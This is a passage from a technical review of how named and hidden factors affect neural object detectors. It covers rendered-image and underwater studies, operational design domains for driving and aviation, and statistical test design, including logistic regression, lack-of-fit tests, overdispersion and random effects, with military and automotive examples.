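The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. For every network and object, Galella and colleagues fitted one formula with only linear terms and another that also included squares and products of two factors. They scaled the factors and the margin to the same spread. Because the factors are nearly independent, the square of a linear coefficient is roughly the share of variance that the term explains, so a coefficient of −0.5 would mean about 25 percent.

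Camera distance had the largest average linear coefficient, and the margin shrank as distance grew. Elevation had a strong squared effect, so the margin fell steeply for views from far above or below. Distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors in all 20 networks, which ranged from AlexNet (57 percent accuracy on ImageNet) to ConvNeXt-Base (84 percent). Roll and background saturation also mattered, while the three light factors mattered less.

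This is some of the best evidence for a short list of factors. Distance largely determines the number of pixels on target, and elevation corresponds to the depression angle in the radar tests. Testers often set both. Galella and colleagues suggest that the networks fail at distances and elevations that were rare in their training images. If so, the 20 networks' agreement may partly reflect shared training data, since they all learned from ImageNet.

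The ranking also depends on the ranges the researchers chose. Distance varied eightfold and light power tenfold. Suppose distance explained 40 percent of the variance and its effect were linear. For the same network, halving the range of distances would cut distance's contribution to a quarter, from 40 parts to 10, and leave the other 60 parts unchanged. Distance would then explain 10/70, or 14 percent, of the variance.

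Every background in MAPS was a single color, so background could have little effect on the results. In *ContextShift*, plain colors raised misses much less than real scenes did. MAPS also offers no control over occlusion, surface texture or neighboring objects, so it can't show whether distance matters more than they do.

### What the regression can miss

The regressions give a share of explained variance for each network and object, but this share doesn't measure the influence of hidden variables. For one rendered object, the nine factors determine the image almost completely, and the image determines the margin, so in principle the factors explain nearly all the variance. What the regressions miss is mainly due to curves and interactions too complicated for squared terms and products to capture.

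These patterns can differ between networks with similar accuracy. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (69.76 and 69.78 percent) and similar accuracy on the rendered images, but they differ markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light power. When Galella and colleagues varied background hue and camera direction around a single strawberry, the networks were confident on clearly different combinations.

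The analysis also leaves out variation between objects of the same type. Galella and colleagues rescaled the margins separately for each object, which removes differences in overall difficulty between objects. A network could recognize one chair in nearly every image and another in almost none, and both chairs could still have the same coefficients. For a planner with two borrowed tanks, the difference between the tanks may matter as much as the effect of range.

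Results by category suggest that such differences can be large. The networks recognized soccer balls in most scenes, but nearly all of them had trouble with eels, and none recognized a scarf in any of the sampled images. But when Galella and colleagues used a program to search for favorable settings of the nine factors, ResNet-50 recognized 99.5 percent of the 2,618 objects in at least one image.

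### Unusual poses and combined changes

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, studied one factor, pose, more closely. They rendered 17 objects, including a tank, a cannon and a jeep, and rotated them away from upright. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 points across 38 networks, with individual drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 points. The most robust network still mistook a tank rotated by 90 degrees for a shield.

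They also changed the objects' size and pose together and found that a simple rule predicted the result for most networks:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rotated, rescaled}) \approx P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rotated}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rescaled})$$

For example, a network that is right 80 percent of the time on rotated objects and 70 percent on rescaled ones should be right 56 percent of the time on objects with both changes. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a response surface for the logarithm of accuracy would need no interaction term for the two factors. This supports the use of small test designs, which assume that most interactions are weak. But it also means that whether two factors interact depends on whether the formula predicts accuracy or its logarithm.

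Pose and background combined less simply, and their interaction differed between networks. When Abbas and Deny rotated an object within the picture, weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright, whereas the best networks did better if the background turned with the object. An interaction between pose and background fitted to one version of a detector could therefore have the opposite sign in the next version.

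### Simple backgrounds in murky water

Badly labeled factors can mislead, as underwater images show. In *Why Domain Matters*, a preliminary study from April 2026, Wille, Miller and colleagues trained YOLO26n to find sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish on the seabed. Software labeled each photograph for eight properties, including visibility, brightness, color, object size and background complexity. Mean average precision was 90 percent on complex backgrounds and 74 percent on simple ones, although clutter usually makes objects harder to find.

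At a fixed confidence threshold, the detector missed a slightly larger share of the animals on complex backgrounds than on simple ones. Wille and colleagues traced much of the 16-point difference in average score to scallops. Very few scallops appeared on simple backgrounds, so the detector's score for them there was unstable, but that score made up a quarter of the average.

In July, Wille and colleagues published a larger study under the same main title, with 18,852 photographs, three detectors and five training runs for each. The detectors again scored better on complex backgrounds, by 13 to 17 points, but this time the team attributed the difference to visibility. Almost all the simple backgrounds occurred in photographs with low visibility. Murky water makes a background look simple by hiding rocks and weeds, and it also makes the animals harder to find.

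The labels made this confounding worse. In the April study, the software rated background complexity by counting edges and distinctive points, and rated visibility partly by how sharp the edges were, so murk lowered both ratings. A tester who used software to label terrain from hazy images would have the same problem, but could avoid it by taking the terrain from a map and the visibility from an instrument.

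Visibility may not account for the entire background gap. The detectors scored 17 points higher on average in high visibility than in low, and the background gap averaged 15 points. But complex backgrounds also occurred in moderate visibility, where the gain is presumably smaller. Comparing simple and complex backgrounds in equally murky water would help separate the two effects. The same comparison in clear water is nearly impossible with these photographs, because simple backgrounds rarely occur there.

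Color had a similar problem. The detectors did best in blue water, scoring about 20 points higher than on photographs with natural colors, even though blue images were rare in training. But 60 percent of the blue images had high visibility, compared with 10 percent of all images. RT-DETR scored 13 points higher in crowded scenes than in sparse ones, while Faster R-CNN scored 6 points lower.

The boxes people draw can also contain errors that vary with the factors. Wille and colleagues compared the original and revised labels for 4,260 of the photographs. The revision raised the number of labeled animals from 34,433 to 72,982, and photographs of small animals needed about four times as much correction as those of large ones. Object size explained about 14 percent of the variation in correction rates and crowding about 12 percent, while none of the other six properties explained more than 3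 percent. With the original labels, correct detections of small scallops would often have been counted as false alarms.

### The size of the unexplained part

Unnamed differences between image collections can affect accuracy more than a named factor does. Abbas and Deny tested their 38 networks on photographs of ten kinds of object from three collections. Average accuracy was 10.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although ImageNetV2 closely followed the original collection procedure. It was another 5.2 points lower on CO3D, for which people filmed objects while walking around them. The unnamed difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 therefore lowered accuracy twice as much as the more varied viewpoints in CO3D.

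Abbas and Deny attribute part of the first drop to overfitting to ImageNet. The second drop was much smaller than the 29.5-point drop for rendered objects, perhaps because people rarely turn objects such as benches upside down to film them. Four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on CO3D as on ImageNetV2.

How much variation the factors leave unexplained depends on what varies in the collection. For a single object in MAPS, where everything except the listed factors stays fixed, the unexplained share is close to zero in principle. In ImageNet-X, where everything varies, the three factors most overrepresented among the transformer's errors leave more than 99 percent of the variance unexplained. A test site with two borrowed tanks and one stretch of desert is closer to MAPS. Range and viewing angle could explain most of the variation in a detector's scores there, but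 much less of it on other tanks in other deserts.

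## Lists of operating conditions in automated driving and aviation

A self-driving car encounters far more varied conditions than a tank on a test range, and its maker can't choose what the streets will look like. Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers therefore list many more conditions than military testers do. They call the stated conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain, or ODD.

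ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, contains the standard list for cars, which has three classes of conditions. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, light and particles in the air. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. Each class branches into attributes, which correspond to factors, and most attributes have a set of values, which correspond to levels.

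The table shows how the number of cells grows as a developer adds attributes. The first five rows use the standard's values, and the last three use simplified values.

| Attribute added | Levels | Cells so far |
|---|---|---|
| Road type, from motorway to parking space | 8 | 8 |
| With or without active traffic management | 2 | 16 |
| Lane markings: clear, blurred, temporary or none | 4 | 64 |
| Straight or curved | 2 | 128 |
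| Uphill, downhill or level | 3 | 384 |
| No rain, light rain (below 2.5 mm per hour) or heavier rain | 3 | 1,152 |
| Day or night | 2 | 2,304 |
| Pedestrians present or absent | 2 | 4,608 |

Ten more yes/no attributes would multiply the total by 1,024, to about 4.7 million cells. Testing them all at one minute per cell would take nine years. Combinatorial test sets, also called covering arrays, need far fewer runs. Some cells are impossible, since the standard defines motorways as roads closed to pedestrians, but the list still contains more combinations than anyone will drive.

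DOT&E keeps its lists short by choosing factors with large expected effects, whereas ISO gives all attributes equal importance. The lists differ because they serve different purposes. An ODD defines where the system may drive, for use by buyers, regulators and the car. In one of the standard's examples, a car may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain, so rain must be detected. Attributes therefore need objective limits that the system can monitor.

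The way a developer writes the list also determines who is responsible for conditions not on it. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which include everything except the listed exclusions, from restrictive ones, which include only what they list. If wet leaves on the road are not mentioned, the car should handle them under a permissive definition but stop driving itself under a restrictive one. In the restrictive case, it can do so only if it recognizes the leaves as something unlisted.

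Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, considered the standard too detailed for comparing products. They reduced it to country, road users, road type, light and weather, and speed, with a sixth category for special requirements. They kept conditions that depend on how people use the system or that strongly affect its technical abilities, and dropped wind and temperature. Using their list means assuming that a system approved for a type of road can handle all the markings, surfaces and signs that usually occur there. This does little harm when comparing products, but using "desert" as a level in a test plan requires the same kind of assumption about soil and scrub.

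### How a condition leads to harm

A list of places where a car may drive doesn't explain what could go wrong there. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning harm from a system in which nothing has broken but whose design is not good enough for the situation. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, illustrate its chain of cause and effect with a stop sign:

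1. The car meets a kind of stop sign that was absent from the training data. This is the triggering condition.
2. The network has a weakness, because it can't generalize to such signs.
3. The network produces a wrong output and reports no stop sign.
4. The car drives into the intersection, which may lead to a crash.

A perception error does not always lead to dangerous behavior. If the network mistakes one sign that requires stopping for another, the car still stops. Testers will therefore record an error if they count wrong labels, but not if they count dangerous behavior.

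Unlike a factor, a triggering condition is specific to a system. Night, a level of the factor "time of day", is a triggering condition only for a system that works badly in the dark. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023) therefore treat each condition as "potential" until tests show that it makes the results worse than normal.

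In a simulator, "heavy snow at night" becomes visibility of at most 500 m, light below 1 lux and four-fifths of the usual road friction. These three limits determine only a small part of the image. If snow reduced contrast the way fog does, a car 50 m away would keep about two-thirds of its contrast at 500 m visibility. Flakes on the lens, buried lane markings or a white van against white ground could impair the perception model more, and the limits specify none of them.

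ISO 21448 also separates known scenarios from unknown ones. Engineers can reproduce a known dangerous scenario, improve the system or exclude the scenario from the ODD. They can do none of this for a scenario they haven't thought of. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the standard instead requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring the system in operation. Tests built from the list can't supply much of this evidence, because they include unlisted conditions only by accident.

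Monitoring is necessary because the world changes after testing. When electric scooters appeared, many datasets contained none, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally label the rider a pedestrian. A list of operating conditions that was complete before then would have needed a new entry.

### Searching for a missing condition

Developers can also look for unknown conditions in recordings they already have. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from the car supplier Bosch that combines a statistical test with expert judgment.

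The experts first arrange the known conditions in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. In the example, weather affects the light and the state of the road, which in turn affect reflections. The chance of a miss depends directly on reflections, on occlusion (another object hides part of the vehicle) and on truncation (part of the vehicle is outside the field of view). The training data then fill in the tables. For a combination $u$ of these three conditions, the estimated chance of a miss is

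$$\theta_{\text{miss}\mid u} = \frac{M[u,\text{miss}]}{M[u]}$$

where $M[u]$ is the number of training objects with that combination and $M[u,\text{miss}]$ is the number of those that the detector missed. This is simply the miss rate of a cell.

The program then flags scenes that these rates don't explain. Suppose the table gives a 2 percent chance of a miss for a fully visible car without reflections, and the detector misses such a car. The p-value of the miss is roughly the share of results in the training data that had an equal or lower probability. A result counts as surprising if its p-value is below 5 percent, and the program flags any scene in which more than 5 percent of the results are surprising. The flags are meant to identify lack of fit, which is disagreement with the data beyond what chance explains.

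Grouping results by scene is useful because a hidden factor can make misses cluster, such as scrub that obscures several vehicles. However, a single clearly surprising result is enough to flag a scene with ten vehicles, so chance alone will produce some flags.

Adee and colleagues tried the method on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A car with four lidars on its roof recorded traffic, mostly on European highways, and a neural network detected the surrounding vehicles. The team filled the tables with a random 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest. On average, the program flagged 3.7 percent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine.

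Two experts judged the scenes flagged for misses and found a possible new condition in 33 and none in 29. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. Few planners would think of that last condition in advance. The experts also pointed eight times to wrong labels, which are errors in the test data, not in the detector.

Finally, the team changed the network, filled in its tables again and counted the flagged scenes.

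| Change to the network | Results tested | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Add vehicle activity, such as parked or moving | Misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Add highway or urban setting | Misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
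| Remove truncation | Misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

Traffic density, which is easy to record, accounted for a useful share of the surprises. The results for road setting were inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from urban roads.

The evidence for traffic density is still fairly weak. It was identified and confirmed using the same collection of recordings, and a random split can put nearly identical scenes in both the training and test data. Adee and colleagues also warn that density may be a proxy for a third condition that nobody recorded. They had no labels for trailers, construction or the height of other lanes, so they couldn't retest those. The 29 unexplained scenes may have been due to chance, or the experts may have overlooked something. Analyzing these recordings also couldn't reveal a condition that never occurred in them.

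### Seven orders of detail

Trailers are hard to place on most lists because the difficulty they pose comes from how objects are arranged. *The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting conditions by scale into seven "granularity orders". The last column of the table adds counterparts for a military test.

| Order | What it describes | Driving | Military counterpart |
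|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Domain | City | Desert |
| +2 | Scene | City park | Dry riverbed |
| +1 | Group of similar objects | Vegetation | Scrub |
| 0 | Single object | Car | Tank |
| −1 | Side in view | Front of the car | Side of the tank |
| −2 | Component | A pedestrian's hand | Gun barrel |
| −3 | Surface detail | Lettering or reflections | Camouflage pattern |

A plan that lists only terrain and target type covers orders +3 and 0, but most of the textures and backgrounds that caused errors in the earlier experiments belong to the other orders. Padusinski and colleagues also record relations between orders, because a network may recognize a person in front of buildings but not in front of a park.

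One example shows what this could add. In a simulated test, a car had to recognize a person crossing the road, but it kept failing because its detector mistook a 30 km/h marking painted on the road for another car, and the vehicle stopped. A tester who recorded only the pedestrian's speed and position would have attributed the failure to the wrong part of the scene.

The other example involved a lidar network trained on streets in Karlsruhe, most of them lined with trees and buildings. The researchers noticed that the training data contained few open, flat scenes, so they recorded a road beside a meadow in the same city. The network labeled the road surface more than 5 m away as vegetation. An inventory of the training scenes predicted this error, which the name of the city could not have done. Because this was a single scene chosen to expose a weakness, it gives no estimate of how often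 such errors occur.

Labeling is the main obstacle. Even five entries at each order would allow up to 78,125 chains from domain to surface detail. Padusinski and colleagues labeled their three scenarios by hand and accept that this won't work for terabytes of recordings. They want software to do it, but also require the labels to be fully valid because the systems are dangerous. That is hard to achieve, as the software used on the underwater photographs rated murky scenes as having simple backgrounds.

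### Runways as sets of images

Aviation comes closer to describing the images themselves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the ODD to the machine-learning component instead of the whole aircraft system. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out what this means for a detector that finds the runway in images from a camera in the aircraft's nose. They follow a draft certification standard that calls for a separate operating domain for the component's inputs.

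For the whole system, the domain is a cone of approach with six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the path | −2.2 to −3.8 degrees |
| Sideways angle of the path | −4 to 4 degrees |
| Yaw | −10 to 10 degrees |
| Pitch | −8 to 0 degrees |
| Roll | −10 to 10 degrees |

Dividing each range into four bands would give 4,096 cells, before accounting for differences in airport or weather. But the link between these factors and the image is unusually strong. One matrix converts the positions of the runway's corners into coordinates relative to the camera, and another projects them onto pixels. Engineers can therefore calculate the runway's possible positions, sizes and shapes in the image without training a detector. The apparent width of the runway at the aiming point changes by a factor of about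 37 over the permitted distances.

Weather has no such formula. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into ranges of contrast and brightness, and note that engineers must justify the translation. Two images can have the same average contrast and brightness but very different clouds, so this description will be less complete than that of the geometry.

To describe the contents of the image, the team asked what a person would use to recognize a runway. Primary concepts are essential, such as the four-sided shape and the main markings. Secondary concepts help but may be absent, such as a control tower or tire marks. Tertiary concepts, such as the color of the surrounding fields, should make no difference. A fourth group counts against a detection. Cars and a central divider, for example, suggest a highway.

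The tertiary group is a useful addition to a test plan because it lists things that should not affect the result. If analysis shows that the detector relies on the surrounding fields, the developers have found a background shortcut and can change the training data. However, the groups vary with distance because the markings are not visible when the runway is far away.

Cappi and colleagues also narrowed the domain to suit the detector and the data. They required a single, fully visible runway with standard markings. They limited conditions to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which generated their images, couldn't simulate bad weather or realistic nights. A second image generator later made the weather restriction unnecessary. A narrower domain is easier to cover, provided the aircraft reliably switches the system off outside it.

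When the team checked the images against the domain, they found that few showed the runway at a large size, as it appears just before landing. Their check of how well the images represent real landings was weaker, because they assumed that the test set represented the domain faithfully and compared the training set with it. A good match would show that the two sets are similar, but both could differ from real landings in the same way. The team left the comparison between synthetic and real images for later work.

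### Probabilities for the operating domain

An average miss rate depends on how common each operating condition is, but a list of permitted conditions doesn't include this information. In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed assigning a probability to every cell of the operating domain, using automatic train operation as the example. In the simplest case, if three-sevenths of the animals in a set of pictures are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the cell "black dog" has a probability of one-seventh. Testers then draw cells at random according to their probabilities.

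Writing down the probability of every combination of values would be impractical for a long list, since ten attributes with four values each have 1,048,576 combinations. Wiesbrock's method requires only the 40 probabilities of the individual values, plus simple functions for dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities from these.

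Random drawing also gives testers a rule for when to stop. To measure a miss rate $\hat p$ to within $\pm d$, they need about

$$n \geq \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2 \hat p$$

test cases, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For a miss rate of 10 percent, give or take 2 points, that is about 960 cases. The number of cells doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer list doesn't require a larger test if the only goal is the average. Rare failures do. Measuring a miss rate of one in a million to within half its value would take about 15 million cases, which is why Wiesbrock recommends using simulation as well.

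A correct average can still hide a serious problem. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin 200 times as often. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the stated requirement. But the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Testers who need an assurance for each group must sample enough cases from each, so the number of groups then matters. In a random test of 960 cases, a cell with a probability of one in 10,000 will usually not occur.

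The probabilities are the weak point. Statistics exist for dogs, but not for the objects that might lie on a railway track, let alone for where an enemy will park its tanks. Wiesbrock argues that a rough model is better than none, and reports that rough models did much better than combinatorial test sets in earlier experiments. Writing the probabilities down at least lets a customer dispute them, for example by asking a planner to defend the figure that a sixth of the tanks stand in scrub.

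Properties outside the list have no assigned probability. Randomly chosen real images would still include them in roughly the right proportions. But if a simulator fills the cells, those details come from its stock of models, so a large sample gives a precise estimate of the detector's performance on that stock, which may differ from its performance on real images.

### Planning new recordings

Lists have been most useful for deciding what to record next. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, wanted data for automated trucks and trams, and compared two existing collections with the conditions such vehicles meet. They looked up the roads at the recorded positions in OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. The nuScenes collection, from Boston and Singapore, contained four roundabouts, and TruckScenes, from Bavaria, contained ten. Within 10 km of the center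 of Darmstadt, the map showed 33 roundabouts that trucks could use, along with 49 tram crossings. The team then sent a truck to record at selected locations.

Nobody would have counted roundabouts if they hadn't been on a list. The count shows where the data are insufficient to tell whether roundabouts cause detection errors, though it doesn't show that they do.

The method works best for conditions that already have a database. Kroth and colleagues found that roads and buildings are easy to look up and plan for. Labels rarely include the exact weather, and estimates from weather models may differ from the conditions the vehicle drove in. Labels rarely include roadworks either, and no comparable map of them exists. A developer who starts with the labels that are easiest to get will therefore fill the gaps in road layout first, whether or not these matter most to the detector.

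None of these methods can show that a list is complete. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in a car's operating environment, and Adee and colleagues accept that their network might still be incomplete after many rounds of searching. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties, because a full description would eventually go down to individual pixels.

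They conclude that developers should use the list to plan where and when to record, and let the finer details vary on their own. This requires recording in many real situations rather than on a test track or in a simulator. It gives the same protection as choosing tank positions at random, but across many places instead of one range.

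## Fitting detection probability to factors, and testing the fit

Analysts use the hits and misses from runs, whether at one test range or in many places, to predict detection in untested conditions. They usually fit a smooth curve for the probability of detection with logistic regression, and often check it with a lack-of-fit test. The curve can pass this test even if a factor left out of the regression causes most of the misses.

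### The logistic model

A straight line is a poor model of a probability because it eventually goes below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression instead fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a test varies the range $R$, in kilometers, and the time of day, with $N = 0$ by day and $N = 1$ at night. With an interaction between them, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 R N$$

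where $p$ is the probability of detection. The software finds the coefficients that make the recorded hits and misses most probable.

Suppose the coefficients are 5, −1.2, −1.0 and −0.4. At 2 km at night, the right-hand side is 5 − 2.4 − 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.8. The odds of detection are then $e^{0.8}$, or 2.23 to 1, and the probability is 2.23/3.23, or 69 percent. The same calculation gives the other predictions:

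| Range | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 93% | 69% |
| 3 km | 80% | 31% |
| 4 km | 55% | 8% |

The interaction makes range matter more in the dark. Each extra kilometer multiplies the odds by 0.30 by day and by 0.20 at night.

The analyst can predict the detection probability at 3 km even if every run was at 2 or 4 km, because the model assumes that the log odds change steadily with range. Johnson's curve for human observers makes a similar assumption. A neural detector may violate it, as the infrared detectors did when their scores collapsed between 2.5 and 3 km.

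### A helicopter sight and a ship's radar

In *Applying Advanced Statistical Analyses to Helicopter Missile Targeting Systems*, Keese and Rabinowitz used this method on a Navy test of a camera and laser turret for two types of helicopter. The turret has to keep its laser on a small boat while a Hellfire missile follows the reflected light to the target. Keese and Rabinowitz work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which helps DOT&E plan and analyze tests.

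The plan had seven factors with two levels each: the boat's size, its speed, its angle of view, whether it was maneuvering, whether it was day or night, the type of helicopter, and whether the missile locked on before or after launch. The factors combine into $2^7 = 128$ cells, and the analysis used 128 data points. Crews tracked boats around Chesapeake Bay between August 2012 and January 2013, mostly with training missiles that stayed on the aircraft, though they also fired five real missiles.

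Performance was consistent under most conditions but significantly worse for one combination of three factors, whose names are classified. Keese and Rabinowitz note that this combination would have been hard to isolate by splitting the data by hand. A short list of factors thus revealed a weakness that crews could plan around and engineers could fix.

But the design limits what the coefficients mean. The tracking runs used two types of boat as targets, 26 and 50 feet long, so the estimated effect of size also reflects differences in hull shape, paint and engine heat. All the runs took place in one area, with only about one run per cell.

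Cortes and Ahner (2013) had more repeats. In *Assessment of radar detection performance using design of experiments*, they reanalyzed a test of a naval radar against simulated missiles. The original planners had six factors and 96 cells, and wanted 30 runs per cell, a total of 2,880. They had time for 670, which they chose informally, and they analyzed the results only as pass or fail.

Cortes and Ahner dropped one factor because its data were incomplete. They fitted the distance at which the radar detected the missile to the other five, which they call A to E, using 16, 64 and then 192 runs. A, B and C dominated all three fits, as the sparsity-of-effects principle predicts. The smaller terms were less stable, with an interaction between B and D in the 16-run fit but one between B and E in the 64-run and 192-run fits.

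The team also checked predictions at a middle level of factor A, which neither of the smaller fits had used. The average error was 7.8 for the 16-run formula and 2.0 for the 64-run formula, probably in percent. (The slides give the second average as 2.8, but the eight errors they list average 2.0.) Such a check needs only a few extra runs and tests the curve where the analyst wants to rely on it.

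In *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, Higdon (2001) recommended the same approach for software that recognizes targets in images. At the time, evaluators usually changed one factor at a time from a standard condition, so they could measure the separate effects of camouflage and of parking a vehicle behind an earth wall, but not their combined effect.

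Higdon also objected that evaluators described their images too coarsely. If they recorded the direction a vehicle faced, for example, they could add it to the regression, and some of what had looked like noise would become a measured effect. Higdon demonstrated the benefits on simulated hits and misses generated by a logistic formula, so the demonstration couldn't show whether errors on real images follow such a formula.

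### What a lack-of-fit test compares

A lack-of-fit test compares two kinds of disagreement. One is the distance between the average result in each cell and the fitted curve. The other is the scatter of repeated runs around their own cell average, which statisticians call pure error. For $n$ runs in $C$ cells and a formula with $k$ coefficients, the test uses the ratio

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\bar y_c - \hat y_c)^2 \,/\, (C-k)}{\sum_c \sum_i (y_{ci} - \bar y_c)^2 \,/\, (n-C)}$$

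Here $y_{ci}$ is the result of run $i$ in cell $c$, $n_c$ is the number of runs in that cell, $\bar y_c$ is their average result and $\hat y_c$ is the curve's prediction. If the curve has the right shape, the numerator and denominator estimate the same chance variation, and the ratio should be close to 1.

Suppose a tester records a detector's confidence score in four runs each at 1, 2 and 3 km. The averages are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, while the best straight line gives 0.83, 0.63 and 0.43. The numerator of the lack-of-fit ratio is then 0.0267. If the runs at each distance have a standard deviation of 0.05, the denominator is 0.0025 and the ratio is 10.7. If a straight line were correct, the ratio would exceed 5.1 only 5 percent of the time, so the tester concludes that a straight line is wrong.

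Now suppose that half the tanks in every cell stand in scrub, which lowers their scores by 0.28. The standard deviation within each cell rises to about 0.15. If the three averages stay the same, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the straight line passes the test. Scrub causes almost nine-tenths of the variation within cells, but the test treats that variation as chance and no longer detects the bend in the curve that it found before.

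The test can therefore detect a wrong curve for the named factors, but it generally can't detect a missing factor unless that factor is more common in some cells than in others. For example, if most of the positions at 3 km are in scrub, the average detection rate there drops and the test may show a misfit. But the analyst would probably respond by changing the range curve to fit, and the curve would then be wrong in a desert without scrub.

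The radar study shows how this can happen with real data.

| Runs fitted | Variance explained | Pure error | Lack-of-fit ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93% | no repeats | – | – |
| 64 | 94% | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| 192 | 79% | 2.29 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

In the 192-run analysis, pure error was three times as large as in the 64-run analysis and the factors explained much less of the variance, yet the formula passed the test more easily. Something evidently varied more among the added repeats. Cortes and Ahner don't identify the cause, though they list search time, power, sensitivity and the condition of the equipment as variables outside the formula.

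In a second test, pure error was only 0.14, and factor D, which had not been significant in the first test, had a clear effect. The tests involved different radars, so D may have mattered more for the second radar. But greater scatter also makes it harder to detect the effects of factors on the list.

Tests on hits and misses also cannot detect a hidden driver unless several results share it, for example because they come from the same pass, target or site. Runs at independently chosen positions scatter by the same amount whether or not a hidden driver is present, as in the example of soil and scrub.

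### Passes that differ by more than chance

Suppose a vehicle films the same kind of target on 12 passes, all at the same factor levels, and the tester scores 25 frames from each pass. The detector finds the target in 25, 25, 24, 24, 24, 24, 23, 21, 20, 15, 9 and 6 frames. That is 240 hits in 300 frames, or 80 percent.

If every frame had an independent 80 percent chance of a hit, a pass would average 20 hits with a variance of 25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4. To compare the passes with that expectation, the tester calculates

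$$X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(h_i - 20)^2}{4} = \frac{466}{4} = 116.5$$

where $h_i$ is the number of hits on pass $i$. By chance alone, $X^2$ would average 11, one less than the number of passes, and would exceed 19.7 only 5 percent of the time. The passes therefore differ in some way that the factors don't describe. Statisticians call this extra spread overdispersion.

Overdispersion also means that the test contains less information than the number of frames suggests. If $m$ is the number of frames per pass and $\rho$ is the correlation between frames of the same pass, the variance of the overall hit rate grows by the design effect

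$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In this example, $X^2$ is 10.6 times its expected value, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, since 1 + 24 × 0.4 = 10.6. The 300 frames therefore carry as much information as about 28 independent ones, and the margin of error around 80 percent is about 15 points. Treating all 300 frames as independent would give a margin of 4.5 points.

Filming each pass for longer adds little information. With 250 frames per pass, the tester would have 3,000 frames, but the design effect would be 100.6, so they would provide as much information as about 30 independent frames. Twelve such passes can't provide more than 30, however long they are, because 12/0.4 = 30.

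An analyst who ignores the grouping can also misread the lack-of-fit test. Suppose each cell contains one pass and the analyst treats its 25 frames as repeats. Neighboring frames resemble each other, so the estimate of pure error is too small, and ordinary differences between passes look like a misfit. The analyst may then add bends and interactions to the curve that reflect only where the vehicle drove on those passes. Separate passes in the same cell would show how much of the difference comes from the pass.

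The calculation shows that a hidden factor affects detection but doesn't identify it. To find it, someone has to compare footage of the passes that had 6 and 9 hits with footage of the others. Grouping the results by tank or by site can narrow the search. If one T-72 accounts for most of the misses, its paint or engine heat is a more likely cause than the ground.

Engineers who study how well people find cracks in images divide the variation similarly. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) models the size at which an inspector would just notice a crack. That size depends on the crack, the inspector, their combination, and chance differences when the same person inspects the same crack again. The last part is essentially zero for a fixed network that receives the same image twice. The other three have close counterparts. Some tanks are hard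 for every detector, some detectors are weak on every tank, and one detector may have trouble with a particular tank.

### Site as a random effect

A test at several sites lets the analyst add the differences between them to the logistic model. For daytime runs, the model becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + u_s, \qquad u_s \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $u_s$ raises or lowers the log odds at site $s$. It stands for everything about the site that the factors leave out, such as plants, soil and light. Statisticians call it a random effect because the model treats the tested sites as a sample from a larger population and estimates how widely that population varies.

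*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) uses such a model for software that checks whether a phone camera is filming a live person or a fake, such as a photograph. The only ordinary factor is the capture scenario, which is office light, low light or automatic capture. Random effects account for differences between software systems and between the phones used with each system. Without them, many errors on one bad phone would count as independent evidence about low light.

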